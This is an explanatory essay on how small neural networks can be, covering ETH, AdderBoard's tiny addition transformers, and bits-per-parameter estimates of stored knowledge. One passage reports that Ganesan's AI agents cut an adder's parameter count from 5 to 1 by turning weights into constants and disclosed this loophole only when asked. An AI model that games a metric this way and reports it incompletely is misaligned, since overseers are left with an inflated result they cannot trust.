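NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms if P ≠ NP, but it does not say how much more time is necessary. To fill this gap, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) of Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, which states that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant c > 0. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it is false, and Anthropic released its own soon after. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the new algorithm solves 3-SAT in about

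$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, and the exponent grows more slowly than n.

The NP-hardness results above do not depend on ETH, so they still hold, but the running-time bounds change. Blum and Rivest's construction turns a formula into a dataset whose number of points N is proportional to the formula's size. Under ETH, this implied that deciding whether two hidden neurons suffice takes at least $2^{cN}$ steps for some constant c > 0. That argument no longer works. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is consistent with the new algorithms. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any fixed ε > 0. Under it, the same construction still rules out $2^{N^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, a bound nearly as strong as the one from ETH.

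The repair doesn't work for circuit minimisation. Before Hirahara's proof, Rahul Ilango had shown under ETH that no polynomial-time algorithm handles tables with blanks. His argument concerned circuits of about n gates, and *Constant Depth Formula and Partial Function Versions of MCSP are Hard* notes that trying every such circuit takes about n! steps. For n = 20 that is $2.4\times10^{18}$, roughly the cube of the table's length. For a table of length N, n! is about $N^{\log n}$, so it is more than polynomial only because of the factor of log n in the exponent. Brunner and colleagues say that the weaker hypothesis cannot detect logarithmic factors in the exponent. Hirahara's result makes this loss less serious, but Carmosino and colleagues had hoped to extend Ilango's argument to complete tables, and that plan now needs a different assumption.

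These results don't help anyone minimise an actual network. Szeider (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of Anthropic's type, however well tuned, would gain anything on general formulas with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables.

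### What search can settle

NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, so a search can still succeed on a small task. For threshold networks on bits, a search can even cover all real weights, because only finitely many different neurons exist. There are 104 threshold functions of three bits, 1,882 of four and 15,028,134 of six. To find out whether two hidden neurons can compute a given function of four bits, a program has to try about 1.8 million pairs of threshold functions and check whether some output neuron completes each network, which a laptop can do. For six bits there are about $10^{14}$ pairs, and about $6\times10^{20}$ combinations of three hidden neurons.

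When the data are real numbers, only the ways a neuron can split the data points matter. A line can split 1,000 points in a plane in at most 999,002 ways, counting both choices of which side gets the 1. That gives about $5\times10^{11}$ pairs of splits, which is feasible to search, but the count grows very quickly with the number of inputs.

SAT solvers can handle somewhat larger cases than plain enumeration. A program can encode the statement "some circuit with s gates computes this table" as a formula, with variables for the wiring, the operation of each gate and its value on every row, and pass it to the solver. If the solver proves that the formula has no solution, the function needs more than s gates. Donald Knuth used exhaustive methods to find the size of the smallest circuit for every function of five bits, and the hardest need 12 gates. For larger inputs, exact values need a mathematical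 proof. Parity is the only function whose minimum is known exactly among the explicit functions with lower bounds that Carmosino and colleagues list. It needs 3(n − 1) AND and OR gates for n bits when NOT gates are not counted, or 57 gates for 20 bits.

With ReLU neurons and real weights, the solver has to decide whether a logical statement about real numbers is true, which is practical only for very small networks. Restricting the weights to a short list, such as all multiples of ¼ between −2 and 2, puts the problem in NP and makes it suitable for a SAT solver. If the solver then shows that no network of a given size represents the function, the result applies only to networks with weights on the list.

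For larger networks, engineers use pruning, which removes the weights or neurons that seem to matter least and usually retrains what is left. If the pruned network still does the task, its size is an upper bound on the minimum. It is not a lower bound, even if removing anything more breaks the network, because a network with a different arrangement may be much smaller. For example, pruning the one-hidden-layer network for Telgarsky's sawtooth stops at about a million neurons, because nearly every neuron makes a kink that the function needs, but a deep network represents the same function with only 40.

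## Ten-digit addition and the gap between representing and learning

Adding whole numbers is a single explicit function, and a public contest has produced unusually low upper bounds for it. In 2026 Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents to train the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters. Codex produced one with 1,644, which treated each pair of digits as a single token. Other people soon found smaller networks, and Papailiopoulos keeps the results on a leaderboard called AdderBoard.

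The inputs are any two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999,999,999. The network must contain self-attention and write the sum one digit at a time, reading each digit it writes as further input. The program that runs the network must be generic, so it can't pair up digits or track carries. To qualify, a network must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. AdderBoard ranks networks with hand-set weights separately from trained networks, whose weights come from a learning method that would work on any task.

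On 16 April 2026 the smallest trained network on AdderBoard had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-set one had 10. Zarechnev and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had trained a 57-parameter network in March (*MicroAdder*, 2026), but the board did not list it. In October an AI agent built by Ganesan (*Infinity Machine*, 2026) designed a hand-set network with five parameters in eight minutes for \$1.05. The network got all 10,010 sums right in AdderBoard's own test program. The 57-parameter result dates from March, and somebody may well have trained a smaller network since.

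A network can meet the 99% rule without handling long carries. A carry travels past a pair of digits only if the pair adds up to 9, which happens one time in ten. Suppose a network loses every carry that has to pass three or more such pairs. A carry that long can start at seven places in the sum, with probability 0.45 × 0.001 at each, so the network is wrong on only about 0.3% of random sums. It meets the rule, although it fails on 9,999,999,999 + 1.

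### How five parameters add

Ganesan's network has one attention layer with two heads. Its input lists the digits of the first number, starting with the ones, then a 0, then the digits of the second number and another 0. The digits of the answer follow as the network writes them. This puts digits with the same place value 11 positions apart.

A fixed position code exploits this by mapping positions to points on a circle, going round once every 11 positions. The two ones digits therefore have the same code, as do the two tens digits. An attention head scores each pair of positions by multiplying the cosine of the angle between their codes by the first parameter, λ = 60. Matching positions score 60 and their neighbours about 50.5. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so a neighbour gets less than a ten-thousandth of the weight of a match.

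The first head attends one step ahead on the circle, to the pair of digits the network adds next. It can only average them, so the second parameter, g = 2, doubles the average to give their sum.

The other head attends to the two input digits in the previous place, whose sum is s, and to the digit o that the network wrote there. Combining these gives (s − o)/3. If that place produced no carry, o equals s, or s + 1 if a carry came in, so s − o is 0 or −1. If it did produce a carry, o is 10 lower, so s − o is 10 or 9. The network can therefore detect a carry by testing whether (s − o)/3 is above 1.5. A sigmoid does this with one parameter for its threshold and another for its steepness.

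The last parameter, ω, is a tenth of a full turn. It places the ten digits around a circle, and the network picks the digit k with the largest value of

$$\cos\bigl(\omega\,(a + b + \text{carry} - k)\bigr),$$

where a and b are the current digits. A total of 15 is one and a half turns, which ends at the same point as 5, so the circle drops the tens automatically. For 58 + 67 the steps are:

| Digit to write | Current pair | s and o from the previous place | s − o | Carry | Total and digit |
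|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8 + 7 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 15, write 5 |
| Tens | 5 + 6 | 15 and 5 | 10 | 1 | 12, write 2 |
| Hundreds | 0 + 0 | 11 and 2 | 9 | 1 | 1, write 1 |
| Thousands | 0 + 0 | 0 and 1 | −1 | 0 | 0, write 0 |

The network writes the ones digit first, so the digit it has just written already reflects everything to its right, and the network never follows a chain of carries.

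The five numbers need little precision. By the formula above, ω can be off by 4% and the largest cosine still falls on the right digit, g can be off by about 2.5%, and the two steepness parameters only need to be large. Five or six bits each, or about 30 in all, would probably be enough. Most of the information about how to add is in the wiring, the position code and the order of the digits, none of which AdderBoard counts.

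### What counts as a parameter

AdderBoard counts a reused weight once, and it counts learned position codes but not fixed ones. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a parallel contest on the same task that also counts a reused weight once, but includes frozen weights and any table of numbers the model stores.

The parameter count of Zarechnev and Claude's trained network depends on these choices. AdderBoard counts 57 parameters, leaving out ten values that the program freezes at the start, four for the position code and six for special positions. If the program stores those values as weights, Paradigm's rules raise the total to 67. The network also uses the same 2-by-5 matrix for three purposes and the same five scaling factors in three places. Counting them at every use would raise the total from 57 to 87.

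The parameter counts of some hand-set networks depend even more on counting conventions. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a network that keeps a running total in a single number. Its attention weights shrink tenfold from one digit to the next, which gives each digit its place value, and the network subtracts each digit of the answer as it writes it. It has 95, 36 or 28 parameters, depending on how one treats direct copies and reused values, and its author thinks about 12 is defensible under looser conventions. *TinyAdder*, by the same author, gets to 9 by merging equal values and generating lists of consecutive numbers with a built-in command, which the author admits stretches the counting rules.

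| Network | What the count includes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Running total, hand-set | every nonzero weight | 95 |
| Running total, hand-set | the same without direct copies | 36 |
| *TinyAdder*, hand-set | distinct values that no command generates | 9 |
| Ganesan, hand-set | weights, and constants that act as weights | 5 |
| Ganesan, hand-set | only what the program declares as a weight | 1 |
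| Zarechnev and Claude, trained | AdderBoard's rules | 57 |
| Zarechnev and Claude, trained | frozen values as well | 67 |
| Zarechnev and Claude, trained | AdderBoard's rules, with the shared matrix and scaling factors counted at every use | 87 |

The count of 1 comes from a later session in which Ganesan's agents took two and a half minutes to turn four of the five weights into constants in the program, without changing what the network computed. The agents mentioned the loophole when asked what a reviewer might object to, and a stricter counter restored the total to 5. The previous hand-set record also depends on the counting rule. Ganesan gives it as 6 if a disputed entry is accepted and 10 on a strict count.

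None of these counting rules accounts for numerical precision. The running total needs at least 11 decimal digits in one number, while an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number holds about 7, which is why that network works only in 64-bit arithmetic. If parameters can have unlimited digits, the parameter count means very little, as Boué showed with a one-parameter formula.

### Why there is no useful lower bound

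No theorem says that a transformer needs five parameters to add, or even two. The methods of the earlier sections give almost nothing here.

Bit counting gives no useful lower bound for addition because a program about a line long can print the whole addition table, so the table's Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is tiny. The constant c in the inequality between K(f) and network size is then larger than K(f), which makes the lower bound on W negative.

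The argument that each input needs its own weight fails as well, because in a transformer one shared weight can serve all 20 digits.

Counting messages gives a bound if the network has a single attention layer and writes the answer from the left. The answer's first digit depends on whether the sum reaches $10^{10}$. Any two different first numbers need different messages, because for some second number they give different first digits. The message therefore needs at least $\log_2 10^{10}$, or about 33.2 bits. With H heads that each pass on d values and a total weight, at 16 bits per number, H(d + 1) must be at least 3. One head with d = 2 meets this bound, and the argument does not apply to a network that writes the ones digit first.

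Another obstacle to proving a lower bound is deciding what counts as a parameter. If four weights can be turned into constants, so can ω, which leaves an adder with no parameters. A lower bound would therefore need a fixed list of permitted wirings and constants. For one wiring, a computer could probably check whether any setting of the weights works. Four 8-bit weights have 4.3 billion settings, and nearly all the wrong ones would fail within the first few sums. The result would apply only to that wiring and that precision.

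People have also estimated minimum parameter counts from experience, but smaller networks have since succeeded. AdderBoard's notes mention that several researchers independently saw accuracy drop sharply below about 800 parameters, but trained networks with less than a tenth of that have since passed. Zarechnev and Claude took 36 to 40 parameters as the least that could represent addition, because the hand-set networks they compared theirs with had that many. A month later, the board listed a hand-set network with 10.

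### What training adds to the bill

Zarechnev and Claude calculate that learning ten-digit addition takes 1.43 times as many parameters as representing it (57 versus 40). Compared with five parameters, the factor is more than 11.

Their network learned a method that partly resembles the hand-set one. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* explains that in its 67-parameter predecessor, the digits lie along an arc and attention averages the codes of the two digits being added. The height of the average on the arc gives their sum, and the feedforward layer tests whether it reaches ten. The 57-parameter version, which has to reuse more of its weights, learned a different way to carry that uses the digits already written.

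Some of the extra parameters do jobs that the hand-set networks don't need. Five are scaling factors that keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range, and three encode a special position for the carry. The feedforward layer needs two neurons, because with one the network got only 60% of the digits right.

The choice of training examples mattered at least as much as the design. Sums with long carries are very rare in random data, so *MicroAdder*, evindor's project page, calls for 80% of the early examples to have many carries, with that share falling steadily to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000. An earlier schedule removed these examples whenever accuracy rose, which made accuracy fall again, and the cycle repeated. About one run in ten succeeded at 75 parameters with that schedule, while all three runs succeeded at 74 with the new one. The page lists only one random starting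 point that works for 57 parameters.

The network also learned suddenly. It got almost every whole sum wrong for tens of thousands of steps while it improved on single digits, and then its accuracy on whole sums rose above 90% within a few thousand steps. Researchers call such a late jump grokking. If training stops before the jump, the result can be mistaken for proof that the network is too small.

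The running-total network's author doubts that training could ever find it, because its very large outputs would make training unstable and almost nobody trains in 64-bit arithmetic. A network can learn place values, though. Liu (2026), in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, trained a network whose first layer combines nearby digits directly, and the learned weights were in a ratio of roughly 1 to 10 to 100.

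The gap between 57 and 5 also reflects how much of the solution the designer built in. Ganesan's agent chose a position code with period 11 and an output that wraps at ten, which left only five numbers to set. A random search might well find those numbers because they need so little precision, and AdderBoard accepts any generic search as training. But the resulting network would have learned much less than one that had to learn place values in training.

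### Why larger networks train more easily

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, so it can end at a local minimum, where no small change reduces the error although better weights exist elsewhere. Safran and Shamir studied this in 2018 with data generated by a small ReLU network. A second network of the same size can represent that data perfectly, but they proved that for 6 to 20 neurons there are still local minima with a positive error. In their experiments, training often ended in one. Giving the second network a few more neurons made this much rarer.

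Extra neurons help training because they add directions in which the error can fall. At a bad local minimum, one can split a neuron into two whose outputs add up to the original's, which leaves the network's output unchanged, and then move the two copies apart. In 2020 Safran, Gilad Yehudai and Shamir proved that, under some technical conditions, adding one neuron is enough to turn such a minimum into a point from which the error can fall.

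Guarantees that training always succeeds require far larger networks than representing the data does. In 2019 Simon Du and colleagues proved one for networks with a single hidden ReLU layer of width on the order of $n^6$ for n data points. Samet Oymak and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi reduced the requirement to about $n^2$ parameters for smooth activations. For 50,000 photographs that is 2.5 billion parameters, whereas Baum's construction fits yes/no labels with 50,305. Both numbers are sufficient, but nobody has shown that training needs 2.5 billion. In such wide networks each weight hardly has to move during training, so the output depends almost linearly on the weights, and fitting the data is nearly as easy as linear regression.

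Extra size does not always help. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shaked Shammah studied the parity of an unknown subset of d bits. Small networks can represent every such parity, but the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is correct, and its variance across subsets shrinks like $1/2^d$. For 30 bits the variance is about one part in a billion, which rounding and random sampling easily hide, so gradient descent gets almost no information about the correct subset in a network of any reasonable size.

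### Lottery tickets

In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin offered another explanation of why size helps, the lottery ticket hypothesis. They trained a network, removed the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their original random values, and trained again. On small image tasks, networks with 10 to 20% of the original weights, or fewer, then learned as fast as the full network and reached similar accuracy. The same pruned networks learned more slowly and were less accurate when they started from new random values. Frankle and Carbin concluded that a large network contains many small ones, and that training succeeds when at least one of them happens to start with values that let it learn well.

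The finding held for small networks but needed changes for large ones. For image classifiers trained on ImageNet, Frankle and colleagues had to reset the weights to values from early in training instead of their initial values. Their method also has to train the full network several times to find a ticket, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed for training. It gives only an upper bound on the size needed.

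Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues went further in 2020 and trained no weights. They only chose which weights of a large random network to keep, and the resulting subnetwork classified ImageNet photographs as well as a smaller trained network. In the same year Ankit Pensia and colleagues proved that a random network with twice the depth of a target network, and wider by only a logarithmic factor, contains a close copy of it. The proof approximates each weight by the sum of a subset of random numbers. Since k numbers have $2^k$ subsets, getting within δ of the weight takes about $\log_2(1/\delta)$ numbers. Recording which numbers to keep therefore takes about as many bits as storing the weight to that precision.

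The hypothesis suggests that a 6,080-parameter adder starts with many more chances to learn addition than a 57-parameter one, which fits the scarcity of working seeds. Nobody has tested this directly on these adders.

### Depth that training can use

Most of the results on depth in earlier sections are about which networks exist. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, prove a separation in which a training method also finds the deep network. Their inputs are d numbers that are each 1 or −1, so that a product of inputs is a parity. For eight inputs, the target is a weighted sum of three levels:

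$$x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 + x_7x_8, \qquad x_1x_2x_3x_4 + x_5x_6x_7x_8, \qquad x_1x_2\cdots x_8.$$

On its own, the last product would be as hard to find as any other parity, but the network can build it from the shorter products. The first layer tests products of two inputs and keeps those that correlate with the target, the second tests products of the ones the first layer kept, and so on. With 1,024 inputs, the first layer tests 523,776 pairs, while there are $2^{1024}$ possible products. About $\log_2 d$ layers are enough, and the network size, number of examples and running time all grow polynomially.

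Networks of constant depth and polynomial width have a root-mean-square error of at least ¼ on the same target once d is large enough. Ren and colleagues show that one can replace every activation in such a network with a polynomial and hardly change the output. The network is therefore close to a polynomial of degree far below $\sqrt d$, and no such polynomial can approximate the long products, which make up at least a third of the target.

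The theorem holds only for smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, and for small weights. With one hidden layer, no weight matrix may stretch a vector by more than a factor of $d^{1/512}$, which is about 1.03 for a million inputs. The deep network also learns in an unusual way, one layer and one weight at a time. So the theorem confirms that depth can help with learning, but it gives no sizes for networks trained in practice.

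### Counting the parameters a trained network uses

A trained network may have many weights that hardly affect its error. The local learning coefficient, from the statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, measures this near one particular solution. Take all the weight settings close to the solution whose error exceeds its error by at most ε, and let V(ε) be the volume they occupy. As ε shrinks,

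$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\bigl(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\bigr)^{m-1},$$

where c and m are constants and λ is the coefficient. (It has nothing to do with the λ in the adder.)

Two-parameter examples show how λ works. If the error is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings within ε form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so λ is 1. If the error is $w_1^2$, the second weight has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and λ is ½. In general, each parameter that contributes its own squared term to the error adds ½ to λ, so 2λ is an effective number of parameters. An error of $(w_1w_2)^2$ arises when two weights in successive layers have to multiply to zero. Both weights can affect this error, but the region is a cross with long thin arms and λ is again ½, so the effective number of parameters is 1 rather than 2.

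Nobody can measure that volume directly in a large network. Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed an estimate in 2023. Starting from the trained weights, they add random noise during further training steps, with a pull back towards the start, and record how far the average error rises. For n examples,

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\,\bigl(\text{average error nearby} - \text{error at the solution}\bigr).$$

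With a million examples and an average rise of 0.01, $\hat\lambda$ is about 724, so near that point the network behaves as if it had roughly 1,450 parameters.

If the coefficient measures what a network actually uses, a network with a low coefficient should tolerate more compression, such as rounding its weights. Einar Urdshals and colleagues tested this in 2025 on Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. They rounded the weights, replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, and tried other methods. Their estimates of the coefficient tracked how far they could compress the models, in some cases almost linearly.

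The coefficient still doesn't give a lower bound on the network size a task needs, because it describes only the neighborhood of one solution. A 6,080-parameter adder might have an effective count in the hundreds, and rounding its weights might confirm that count. Yet a network with a different architecture does the same addition with five parameters.

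## How many parameters stored knowledge needs in language models

Counting bits gives a useful lower bound on the parameters a language model needs to store facts such as the founding year of every museum in the world. Knowing a thousand of those years doesn't let anyone work out the next one, so a network that answers such questions without looking them up has to store each answer. Counting gave no useful bound for addition because one line of code can print the whole addition table.

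*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) applies the bit-counting bound to facts. A network with W parameters of b bits that can hold any set of answers to F questions, each with V possible answers, needs

$$bW \ge F\log_2 V.$$

A network that can store any assignment of birth dates to a million people, with 67,200 possible dates, needs about 16 million bits, or a million 16-bit parameters. Applying this bound to the real dates assumes that no short rule generates them. Nobody can prove this, but it is hard to doubt for birthdays.

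### Two bits or 3.6

The bound allows every bit of every weight to store facts. Trained networks store much less, and researchers have measured the gap using data whose information content they know exactly.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on short biographies alone. They generated the biographies from sentence templates for up to 20 million invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. From each model's remaining errors, they calculated the fewest bits it must have stored and divided by its number of parameters. Models of every size and shape they tried stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reuses the test, calculates that each person's attributes,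 excluding the name, contain about 47.6 bits of information. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the attributes of 20 million people would take about 480 million parameters.

Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits lost nothing, while rounding them to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 per string. A string can be encoded in fewer bits when a model predicts it well, so they counted the bits each trained model saved compared with uniform guessing, and increased the number of training strings until the total stopped growing. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the total levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 strings.

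Across 16 model shapes, models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, usually summarized as 3.6. Doubling the precision added only about a third of a bit. Morris and colleagues point out that gradient descent may miss better weights, so these figures are lower bounds on what a parameter can hold. The 3.6 figure is therefore an optimistic estimate for today's training but not a limit, and a method that stored more in each parameter would need fewer of them.

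### The dispute over exponential capacity

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, seemed at first to overturn these figures. They looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorise N random triples of the form (Paris, capital of, France), with N up to 49,920. They tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier work and allowed up to 40,000 passes through the data. The required width grew only with the logarithm of N, so capacity grew exponentially with width. A width of 19 was enough for the largest dataset, with 4,617 parameters in the attention and feedforward layers combined.

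But those 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits, and 4,617 weights at 32 bits each hold at most 148,000, so most of the facts must be stored elsewhere in the network. The network also has an embedding table with 19 adjustable numbers for each of the 16,640 entities and three relations, which adds 316,000 parameters. Counting all the parameters gives 2.2 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues report 2.04 to 2.19 for their six largest datasets, with signs of levelling off. So the figure stays at about 2 even with 40 times as much repetition as Allen-Zhu and Li used.

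The result does not depend on a large embedding table. In another experiment, 9,216 facts concerned only 144 entities, linked by 64 relations, so the table was small and the width had to rise to about 46. That network has roughly 36,000 parameters and stores about 1.8 bits per parameter.

Estimates of the number of parameters needed depend on how thoroughly the models were trained. Xingyu Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. Basareh and colleagues object that the models behind this estimate were trained for only 50 to 200 passes through the data, although recall was still improving up to about 1,000 passes.

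Song and Ye (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to two-layer transformers in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* and got about 0.785 bits per parameter, at the low end of the estimates. Their models learned one random label for each four-token input, whereas Morris and colleagues' models had to predict dozens of tokens per random string. That may explain part of the difference, but nobody seems to have tested it.

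### A billion facts

A billion facts of 40 bits each come to 40 billion bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter they need about 11 billion parameters.

Forty bits is a lot for one fact, since it is most of the information in one of the invented biographies. Bojie Li (2026) estimates in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that a founding year takes about 9 bits, because nearly all founding years fall within a span of about 500 years. At the same number of bits per parameter, a billion founding years would fit into 2.5 billion parameters.

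The rate makes more difference than anything else:

| How the network stores the 40 billion bits | Bits per parameter | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Every bit of a 16-bit weight in use (the counting bound) | 16 | 2.5 billion |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 11 billion |
| Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 20 billion |
| Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 40 billion |
| One random label per input, two-layer transformers | 0.785 | 51 billion |
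| Biographies, each fact seen 100 times, mixed with junk text | 0.05 | 800 billion |

Only the first row is a minimum; the others describe what particular training runs achieved. For the last row, Allen-Zhu and Li added seven useless tokens for every useful one, and the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a marker in front of each useful passage, as a web address might identify an encyclopedia, reduced the loss to a factor of two, which would lower the 800 billion to 80 billion.

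### When the assumptions fail

The estimate of 11 billion parameters assumes that no fact follows from the others. Basareh and colleagues also tested two datasets in which some facts did. In one, every relation was symmetric, as with siblings, and in the other, a third relation followed from the first two, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". With 360 or more facts, both datasets needed a narrower network than random facts did. If half of the billion facts mirrored the other half, the estimate would fall to about 5.6 billion. Training does not always achieve such savings, though. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, the structured facts needed as much width as the random ones.

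The estimate also assumes perfect recall, but tolerating a few errors changes little. If a tenth of the answers may be wrong, a standard inequality of information theory still requires about 35.5 bits per fact, or 9.9 billion parameters. Storing only half the facts halves the number of parameters needed, and real models leave out far more than half. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes.

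A network that can query a search engine or database need not store the facts itself, so the bound applies to the network and the database together. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trains models on anonymised text, so that they learn almost no facts and have to answer from documents supplied with the question. Without documents, a model trained this way with 1.7 billion parameters scored 3.9% on LAMA, a test of simple facts, compared with 34.7% for an ordinary model of the same size. With documents, the knowledgeless models' confidence matched their accuracy better than the ordinary models' did. A counting argument gives no useful lower bound on the size of a model of this kind.

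A model can store a fact without being able to produce it. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, report that the strongest models encode nearly all facts but fail to recall many of them. Counting correct answers therefore underestimates how much a model has stored.

### Larger models recall more

Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, from common knowledge to the research field of a computer scientist with a few dozen citations, and used them to test open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Across 93 models, each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points of accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li cite a similar gain in the older LLaMA family, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.9% on a test of world knowledge and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 63.6%.

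Capacity grows in proportion to size, but accuracy grows only with the logarithm of size, because some facts appear in the training text millions of times and most hardly ever appear. Larger models store rarer facts. Li's straight line is also partly a product of the test's design. A question's tier depends on which of six reference models could answer it, and the five open ones range from half a billion to a trillion parameters, each larger than the last by a roughly similar factor.

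In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues provide independent evidence. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, checked every reference against catalogues, and scored the references from 0 to 1. In three of four model families, ten times as many parameters raised the score by 0.22 to 0.24. Ten times as much published work on a topic raised it by about 0.08. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation among 16 models, and 74 to 94% within a single family.

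Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Accuracy on Li's questions follows the total number of parameters more closely than the number used per token, as one would expect if the facts are spread over all the experts. Allen-Zhu and Li had found the same at a smaller scale. Their mixture of 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters per token, but its capacity fell by only a factor of 1.3.

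### Guessing undisclosed sizes

Because AI companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models, Li used the line in reverse to estimate a model's size from its accuracy. The current version of the paper, which covers models up to June 2026, puts GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

Li's first version estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code raised negative scores to zero, although Li's paper said it did not. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess a lot and lose points for wrong answers. They also judged about 9% of the questions ambiguous or wrong. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they don't consider reliable either. Li agreed that the method could not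 yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and has since dropped the penalty for wrong answers and removed 89 questions.

The estimates also depend on how often a model declines to answer, because declining scores the same as not knowing. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 892 billion parameters, while the estimate for the later Opus 4.8 is 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to later models declining more often.

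*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measures how well models continue fragments of 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet* and the Bible, instead of testing them on obscure facts. Nikolić fitted the method to 19 open models that use all their parameters for every token, and it predicted each model's size to within a factor of two when that model was left out of the fit. For mixtures of experts, the method gives only a minimum size. On 16 open ones, this minimum ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. The method estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters.

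That is compatible with Li's estimate of 1.6 trillion parameters for the same model. The estimates for GPT-4.1 are harder to reconcile. Li's line gives 2.2 trillion, with a range that starts at 677 billion, while Nikolić's curve gives 122 billion before any adjustment. Nikolić would use that figure only to argue for a minimum, so the two methods do not strictly contradict each other, but they leave a very wide range. I would trust neither to better than an order of magnitude for a closed model.

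Neither method is a counting bound, although both rest on the idea that storing facts takes parameters. Li's 1,311 remaining answers, at a generous 40 bits each, would fit into about 3,300 16-bit parameters. A real bound would require the questions to be a fair sample of a known collection. If a model answered half of a random sample from a billion 40-bit facts, it would have to store about half a billion of them, which takes at least 1.25 billion 16-bit parameters. Both methods infer the rest by comparing the model with others of known size, which assumes that developers trained all of these models in much the same way.

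### Skills that need fewer parameters every year

Li also tested whether newer models recall more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn an earlier version of this result, for instance by allowing for differences between companies and model families, but it held up every time.

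Scores on other tests did rise. The last column below gives Li's estimates of the monthly gain at fixed size, based on scores that the models' makers published:

| Test | What it mostly measures | Models | Points gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions, with more reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
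| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science problems | 30 | 1.99 |

At two points a month, scores for models of a fixed size rise 24 points a year. Some of that gain may not be real, because popular test questions end up in training data. Sturb and LawrenceC report that scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, also improved at fixed model size over the same period, often dramatically.

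According to Li, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU. The older model showed that 70 billion parameters were enough for that score, which is an upper bound on the number needed. The failure of smaller models in 2023 showed only that the training methods of the time had not found weights that reached that score. Similarly, 6,080 parameters was an upper bound for addition, and somebody later trained a network with 57.

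A network can need fewer parameters to learn a skill than to memorise the answers, because the skill has a shorter description than the list of answers. Song and Ye trained transformers on division modulo a prime, where the answers follow a rule. At the rate they measured, memorising the training answers for the prime 113 would take about 55,000 parameters. The smallest models that answered nearly every pair correctly, including pairs absent from the training data, were slightly smaller than that. No network can do this on random labels, where there is nothing to learn except the answers.

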